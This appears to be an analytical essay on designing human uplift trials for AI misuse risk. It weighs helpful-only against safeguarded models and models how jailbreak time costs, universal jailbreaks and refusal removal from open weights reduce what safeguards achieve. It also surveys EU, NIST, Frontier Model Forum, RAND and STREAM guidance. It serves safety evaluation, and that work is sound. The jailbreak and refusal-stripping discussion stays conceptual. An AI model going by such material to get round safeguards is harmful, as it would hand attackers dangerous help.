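The developer first estimates how the chance of success grows with time, both without the model and with a helpful-only version. It then asks red teamers to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests from the safeguarded model, and records how long each one takes. If an attacker makes Q requests a day and needs E(r) extra days to get r of them past the safeguards, then:

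chance of success with safeguards after (r ÷ Q + E(r)) days = chance of success without safeguards after (r ÷ Q) days

The attacker makes the same progress, but later. The developer averages the chance of success over the amounts of time that attackers are willing to spend, then multiplies this average by the number of attempts a year and the damage from each success. The developer then subtracts the risk without any model to get the post-mitigation uplift.

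Suppose 100 people a year try to bake forbidden sourdough. Half give up after 30 days and half after 90. Each asks one question a day. With a helpful-only model, the chance of producing a loaf is 2% after 10 days, 10% after 30, 24% after 70 and 30% after 90. These numbers are invented.

| Situation | Success within 30 days | Success within 90 days | Loaves per 100 attempts | Loaves added by the model |
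|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 1% | 5% | 3 | – |
| Helpful-only model | 10% | 30% | 20 | 17 |
| Every question takes two extra days of jailbreaking | 2% | 10% | 6 | 3 |
| One universal jailbreak takes 20 days to find, then works freely | 2% | 24% | 13 | 10 |

In the third row, each day of help takes three days to get, so someone with 30 days gets only ten days' worth. The safeguards remove 14 of the 17 extra loaves, or 82%. In the last row, finding a jailbreak takes 20 days. Someone with 30 days still gets only ten days of help, but someone with 90 days gets 70, and the safeguards then remove only 41% of the uplift. If somebody publishes the jailbreak, users no longer need to spend 20 days finding it, and all 17 extra loaves come back.

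A red-teaming figure such as "50 hours to a universal jailbreak" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how long each later answer takes to obtain. Anthropic found that the eighth question still took at least three hours. This suggests that some of the work must be repeated for later questions, although three hours is a small delay in a project that lasts for months.

The red team can measure the extra time, and an uplift trial can help estimate the benefit of the helpful-only model. Experts have to guess most of the rest, including the number of attempts, the damage and how long attackers would persist. The trial provides only a small part of the risk model's inputs, because a two-day trial doesn't show how the chance of success grows over 90 days. By its own description, the safety case uses a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and it recommends choosing cautious values.

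It also recommends measuring some safeguards separately. Constant account bans would leave red teamers little time to look for jailbreaks, so the developer lets them continue after each ban and adds a time penalty. Another team measures how long it takes to get a new account. The red teamers should be more capable than the attackers they represent, whom the safety case defines as novices with less than $30,000.

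The same risk model can estimate how quickly a developer must react. In one simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly defeated all the safeguards, and three months passed before the risk exceeded the acceptable level. A developer that could fix the problem or restrict access within one month would have acted in time. The three-month delay comes from assuming that attacks take a long time to prepare, and the method does not work well for harms that need only a few answers.

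### Running the trial again instead

A developer could avoid most of these assumptions by giving the safeguarded product to a new group of participants, as Amazon did in its retest. Such a trial would capture effects that the time-cost model leaves out, such as people giving up, asking different questions or learning something useful from harmless answers. It could test harmless-looking questions better than any of Anthropic's other six routes.

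A trial on the safeguarded model would be much worse at finding rare successes. If one attacker in a hundred can get past the safeguards, a group of ten participants has only about a 10% chance of including one. The trial also wouldn't measure the risk from stolen weights, misused exemptions or contractors who use the model without classifiers.

| | Rerunning the human trial | Estimating from red teaming |
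|---|---|---|
| Work involved | About 320 hours for two groups of ten people working 16 hours each, plus recruitment and grading | Over 3,000 hours in one early Anthropic study, plus the original uplift trial |
| Time to update | Days of participants' work, then expert grading | Hours for automated tests of a new classifier; longer for new red teaming |
| What makes the result out of date | A change to the model, the safeguards or the available jailbreaks | The same changes, but the developer can often update one input and keep the rest |

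Estimating from red teaming is therefore not necessarily cheaper. Its main advantage is that the developer can keep doing it while the product is in use. Anthropic changed its classifiers repeatedly between May 2025 and February 2026, and generally ran a dedicated bug bounty before a significant change. Running a new human trial each time would have been slow, and a new jailbreak could have quickly made the latest result obsolete.

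The helpful-only result lasts longer because changes to the classifiers don't affect it. It still goes out of date when the developer releases a more capable model, as the Opus 4 figure did when Anthropic used it for Opus 4.6.

A human trial can also supply one input to the indirect estimate. Anthropic's three-group trial, for example, tested how useful the model remained after a particular jailbreak. The company doesn't need to recruit participants to update its estimate of how often attackers would have such a jailbreak.

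## Which version should a trial use?

Anthropic usually gives trial participants a helpful-only model, while most independent researchers use commercial ones. Access explains much of the difference, but there are also good arguments for each choice. These arguments matter most when a research team can run only one AI arm.

### The case for a helpful-only model

Safeguards can fail, so a trial that leaves them on may measure a protection that doesn't last. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report on industry practice, recommends keeping "low-refusal models" purely for testing, on the grounds that ordinary safety training hides abilities that even attackers with few resources could reach through jailbreaks or simple retraining. Developers also sometimes remove safeguards themselves, either on purpose, as with Anthropic's exemptions, or by accident, as with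 its contractors.

This reasoning applies only until better security and resistance to jailbreaks make safeguards "significantly harder" to get around. The report appeared in April 2025, a month before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with new classifiers. Fewer novices could probably get unsafeguarded help from Opus 4 than from earlier chatbots. The chance that safeguards will fail is still a good reason to measure H, the helpful-only score, but it doesn't mean that every attacker already has that much help.

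If a model's weights are published or stolen, attackers can also avoid most safeguards by running it on their own computers. This is a nearly decisive reason to test the helpful-only version when the weights are published. If the concern is theft, novices, the usual participants, may be the wrong people to test, because a government that can steal a major developer's weights probably also employs biologists and can retrain the model. A trial about theft needs expert participants, such as the teams Anthropic recruited for Claude Mythos 5, unless the main worry is that the thief will share the weights with everyone.

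A third argument is that a low score with a helpful-only model can show that safeguards are unnecessary for that task, whereas a low score with a safeguarded model may only reflect refusals. However, the trial must be precise enough to rule out a dangerous gain. Suppose the sourdough developer considers a gain of 15 percentage points dangerous, and its helpful-only group beats the control group by 2 points. With ten people in each group and a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% margin of error is about 14 points, so the true gain could be as high as 16. With twenty people in each group, the margin falls to about 10 points, and the same result would rule out a dangerous gain.

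Low scores are also becoming rarer as models improve. Anthropic, for example, could not dismiss the risk from an unsafeguarded Mythos 5. When H is high, the developer still has to find out how much of that help the public can get. A high safeguarded score, however, is close to conclusive, because it means the safeguards failed to stop ordinary participants. A developer that already suspects its safeguards are weak might therefore learn more by testing the public version first.

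The last argument for using a helpful-only model is that the result still applies if the filters change, but it can become outdated in other ways. The Frontier Model Forum warns that people often find better prompts and tools soon after a model's release, and suggests leaving a buffer for this or treating a test result as valid for a limited time. People also get better at using chatbots, so a trial from 2025 could understate how much the same model would help a more practised user in 2026.

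### The case for a safeguarded model

Most people who try to misuse a chatbot will only use the public product, so a trial of that product reflects their situation better than a trial of a helpful-only model.

But most of the risk may come from unusual users. In the earlier sourdough example, only the tenth of users who got past the safeguards produced edible bread. A trial could describe the other nine-tenths accurately and still miss the danger. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide from the standards agency NIST, therefore suggests that uplift researchers pay particular attention to participants with unusually high scores, even when the average gain is modest. Along with the mean, researchers running a safeguarded trial should report the best plans and how the participants who wrote them got the necessary answers.

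A helpful-only result can also exaggerate the present risk. Someone who applied the sourdough ratio of 2.4 to the public product would expect an uplift of 140%, seven times the 20% given by the actual ratio of 1.2. A developer that overestimates the danger may block legitimate biology questions.

Clear labelling removes much of this problem. Anthropic's warning about well-resourced attackers, for example, specified "the unsafeguarded Mythos 5". Labelling cannot correct the opposite mistake, in which a developer relies on a reassuring score from a safeguarded model and someone then publishes a jailbreak. If the harm could be an epidemic, underestimating the risk is usually worse than overestimating it.

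The best argument for a safeguarded trial is that it shows how people respond to safeguards, which replaying old prompts through a classifier cannot show. But ordinary participants may be poor substitutes for attackers. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends that tests of safeguards compare the testers' skills, resources and time with those of a real attacker, and reward testers for succeeding. If testers are weaker than the attacker, the organisers can give them more access or make the task easier. A trial could follow this advice by paying a bonus for good plans, allowing other chatbots and supplying the best available jailbreak. Its result would then be closer to J, the score with a supplied jailbreak, than to the score of someone casually using the product. That result is often more useful, because an attacker who plans for months is unlikely to stop at the first refusal.

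### What would a third group cost?

Testing both versions against an internet-only control arm answers more questions than testing either alone, but if the number of participants is fixed, every comparison becomes less precise. Splitting 60 people into three groups of 20 instead of two groups of 30 widens the margin of error on each difference between groups by a little over a fifth. Keeping the original precision takes 90 people. At 16 hours each, the extra 30 add 480 hours of participant time, plus the time needed to grade their plans.

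Groups of unequal size are sometimes a better design than equal ones, because some differences in scores may be much larger than others. The table shows how many people each group needs for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. It uses the invented sourdough scores (25% with the internet, 30% with the safeguarded model and 60% with the helpful-only model) and a standard deviation of 15 points.

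| Comparison | True difference | People in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model and internet | 35 points | About 5 |
| Helpful-only model and safeguarded model | 30 points | About 6 |
| Safeguarded model and internet | 5 points | About 140 |

Adding a safeguarded group takes far more participants than adding a helpful-only group. A team that plans to compare 140 people using the public product with 140 using the internet could add ten people with a helpful-only model and increase the total by less than 4%. A developer with a ten-person helpful-only trial would need hundreds more people to detect the small uplift that remains with safeguards. These numbers depend on the invented scores, but a small effect always takes more people to detect than a large one.

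The developer may not need to detect that small uplift. If a gain of 15 points is dangerous and the true gain is 5, a trial with about 35 people in each group has an 80% chance of ruling out the dangerous level. Adding ten people who use a helpful-only model brings the total to 80. A group of 35 would still often miss rare successes, because it has only about a 30% chance of including a one-in-a-hundred attacker, compared with about 75% for a group of 140.

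Three groups also allow three comparisons, which raises the chance of at least one false positive from 5% to about 12% if researchers test each one separately. They can avoid this by choosing one main comparison for each decision in advance or by using a stricter test. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets the significance level for new causal claims at 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. A trial would then need about 70% more participants to have the same chance of detecting an effect, which few misuse trials could manage.

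A cheaper plan is to run the helpful-only trial first and recruit a safeguarded group only if the result is worrying. But the original control group becomes a worse comparison over time, because search engines change, AI-written pages spread, and people recruited six months later may differ from the first group. If the developer reuses the old control scores, participants are no longer randomly assigned to the two groups being compared, so it should recruit at least some new control participants alongside the safeguarded group.

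### Who can get a helpful-only model, and who can use it?

Developers can make a helpful-only model whenever they want, but outsiders usually have to ask for one. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, note that outside testers may not have access to the latest models before release, and that developers can find it simpler to do the testing themselves. They also argue that developers have an incentive to test too little or report too little, because evidence of danger brings extra safety work. Outside researchers therefore have the least reason to understate a model's risk, but they often lack the helpful-only version that would best reveal it.

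The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, could improve this. Under Measure 3.5, developers who sign it give enough independent evaluators free access to their models after release, including the version with the fewest safeguards against the risk in question, "such as the helpful-only model version, if it exists". Developers also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

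The words "if it exists" mean that this measure does not oblige a developer to make a helpful-only version. Developers also write the criteria for choosing evaluators, and they need not provide this access for a model that is no riskier than one already judged safe. The measure covers evaluators but does not specify whether an evaluator could let dozens of trial participants use the model. Developers can provide access on their own premises, which would make a trial more secure but limit who could attend.

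Even researchers with access to a helpful-only model have to consider what participants will learn, because a trial that finds uplift may have taught some of them a dangerous skill. The danger grows with the uplift, so the most informative trials are also the riskiest to run. The Frontier Model Forum recommends isolating test environments, replacing dangerous tasks with harmless substitutes, selecting participants carefully and containing dangerous answers. OpenAI followed similar principles in its GPT-4 trial.

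Vetting protects the public but changes the sample. The U.S. AI Safety Institute wants participants' expertise to match that of the attackers they represent, and people who pass a background check may differ from those attackers in other ways. Vetting only one group, as OpenAI did in its trial, also undermines the comparison between groups. Organisers should vet everyone, including people who will have only the internet, before assigning them to groups. The trial will then represent a narrower population, but the difference between its groups will still be meaningful.

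Ethics review can narrow the options further. Reviewers must consider people outside the trial as well as the participants, and may reasonably object to giving untrained volunteers both an unrestricted model and a realistic weapons task. They might accept the unrestricted model with a harmless task, or the realistic task with the public product. Using the harmless task gives a fairly good estimate of H if that task is a good proxy. Using the public product measures S, the score with the safeguarded model, directly but leaves H unknown. For laboratory trials, the U.S. AI Safety Institute also points to oversight rules, treaties and regulations, which apply whichever model participants use.

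### What does the guidance ask for?

Official and expert guidance generally favours testing models without safeguards, and some of it also calls for testing with them. Little of it specifically covers which version to give trial participants.

The EU code contains the most detailed provisions. It is voluntary, as the research centre CSET explains, but it helps developers comply with binding rules. The European Commission gained the power to enforce those rules on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. The code lists "human uplift studies" among several acceptable kinds of test. Under Appendix 3.4, testing teams get the model version "with the fewest safety mitigations implemented" where appropriate. They also need enough engineering support to find refusals that could lead to "artificially lowered capability estimates".

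Appendix 3.3 requires developers to test their safeguards, including "under adversarial pressure", and to do so more thoroughly the more their decision about acceptable risk depends on them. This is a sensible rule for deciding when a trial needs a safeguarded group. A developer has little reason to test people with the classifiers on if the model would be safe without them, but a strong reason if the whole argument for release depends on them.

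A developer could still follow the code without giving a helpful-only model to any trial participant. It could use that model for benchmarks and expert questioning, and test the safeguards through red teaming. Measure 4.1 adds a general safety margin, which must account for both tests that understate a model's abilities and safeguards that attackers get around.

In its draft, NIST asks developers to consider testing "the model without safeguards, the model with safeguards", and the model inside a finished product. This advice appears under red teaming, while the separate advice on uplift studies covers matters such as sample size, time limits and participants' expertise. NIST recommends giving participants as much time as an attacker would have, or reducing the task in proportion. That matters particularly for a safeguarded group, which loses some of its time to refusals. NIST's *Updated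 Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) describes the draft as voluntary and invites comments until March 2025.

The Frontier Model Forum gives the most direct recommendation, which is to use low-refusal models, but it does so in a chapter on testing whether a model removes particular obstacles for an attacker. In its chapter on simulated attacks, which covers uplift trials, it treats a low result as evidence that the risk before safeguards is small. If the model performs well, the same kind of trial can help a developer judge whether its proposed safeguards would be adequate. This suggests an order of testing similar to the cheaper plan above.

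RAND's work is less specific about versions. RAND's 2025 guidance, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* describes it, sets out good practice for designing, implementing, running and documenting evaluations. Its broad definition of uplift fits a trial with either version. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, RAND's report on a human uplift study, recommends that regulators make developers report the "potential AI uplift that their models provide". Either H − C or S − C would satisfy this wording, so a rule based on it would need to specify which.

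*STREAM (ChemBio)* is mainly about disclosure. At a minimum, a developer must identify the version behind each result, state whether it is the one the public will get, and list the safeguards that were active. If the developer tested only a different version, it must also estimate how that version's abilities compare with the public model's to get full marks. The standard says developers should "ideally" test models both with and without safeguards. Its formal criteria cover benchmarks, but these requirements would not be hard to apply to a trial.

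| Guidance | Version | Relevance to trials with people |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Fewest safeguards for testing teams; separate tests of the safeguards | Lists uplift studies as one possible method |
| U.S. AI Safety Institute | With safeguards, without them, and in a finished product | Version advice is for red teaming |
| Frontier Model Forum | Low-refusal | Treats trials as evidence about risk before safeguards |
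| RAND | Open in its recommendation on reporting uplift | Recommendation follows a human uplift study |
| *STREAM (ChemBio)* | Disclosure required; both versions ideal | Criteria are for benchmarks |

### How well do published reports comply?

Published trials often disclose less than STREAM requires for benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4 report does well, Anthropic's system cards are less consistent, and Amazon's report on "FarSite" omits which safeguards were active. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* finds that researchers in general often omit the model version and settings. Medicine had a similar problem, and in 2020 an extension of its standard checklist for trial reports added items on the version of an algorithm.

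Developers have a legitimate reason to withhold some details, since a full rubric for a weapon plan could help an attacker. Ho and Berg accept this but doubt that it explains every omission, because reports also leave out harmless details such as how testers drew out a model's abilities. The model version is an even clearer example of a harmless detail, since the words "helpful-only, earlier snapshot" don't help anyone make a virus. For sensitive details, *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends giving them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishing that body's statement about them.

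Some of the missing comparisons may exist but be unpublished. Under the EU code, developers tell the EU's AI Office how a model's risk at full capability differs from its risk with safeguards, and the office does not have to publish this. Outsiders can check only public documents. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) uses such documents to compare eight companies' external testing with the code's provisions.

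### A closed model before release

If a model will stay on its developer's computers, the developer should usually test the helpful-only version first. It should choose participants who resemble the attackers it worries about and set a danger threshold in advance. It should compare that threshold with the top of the confidence interval for uplift, not with the average. If the top is comfortably below the threshold, the developer can release the model without special safeguards for that risk.

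If the result is high or unclear, the developer should assume the model needs safeguards and test them. Red teaming will find more jailbreaks than a group of novices would. A safeguarded group becomes worthwhile when the case for release depends on how ordinary people behave, such as whether they can assemble a dangerous plan from harmless-looking answers. Giving that group the best known jailbreak would make the trial a harder test of the safeguards.

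A developer may not have time for all this before a launch. The Frontier Model Forum describes another approach, in which the developer adds precautionary safeguards, begins a limited release and finishes the detailed tests during it. The helpful-only trial then helps the developer decide whether it can relax those safeguards. Because trials are so expensive, the Forum also suggests running them periodically, rather than for every model, and applying the results to similar models.

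### An open-weight model

If a developer plans to publish the weights, participants in the AI arm should get a version without refusals that the developer has also trained further on the dangerous subject. Anyone who downloads the model can remove its refusals and train it in the same way, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The trial has to happen before publication, while its result can still change the decision to publish.

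A safeguarded group would add little. It could show how much the refusals inconvenience people who never modify the model, but modified copies often appear online, and downloading one takes no special skill. A safeguarded group makes more sense if the developer also runs the model as an online product with classifiers, but the result applies only to that product and should not count in favour of publishing the weights.

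Outside researchers can remove the refusals from these models themselves, without asking the developer. They should check that the edited version still reasons as well as the original on harmless problems, because careless editing can damage its reasoning. They also have to store the edited model securely and control who uses it, as a developer would.

### An independent study of public products

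A team that wants to know what people can do with today's chatbots should use the public products. Independent studies can also compare several companies' models on the same task, a comparison readers can rarely make from company reports. For example, Ho and Berg point out that nobody knows how OpenAI's o4-mini would have performed in Anthropic's weapon acquisition trial.

The team's conclusion must be about the version it tested. A fair summary of a null result would be "Novices using these four products in June 2026 did no better than novices using the internet." The result would not show that AI does not help novices, because refusals could have hidden what the models were able to do. The report should give the dates, the model versions, the number of refusals and what participants did after each one. If a company changes its model or filters during the trial, the team should analyse the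 results before and after the change separately.

Asking the developers for a helpful-only version is still worthwhile, because a test with about ten people could show whether the models could give much dangerous help without their safeguards. If the developers decline, the team could give that group an open-weight model with its refusals removed. The scores could not show how much the commercial safeguards achieved, because they would come from a different model. But if the open model helped participants a great deal, attackers could use it instead of the commercial products, however well those were safeguarded.
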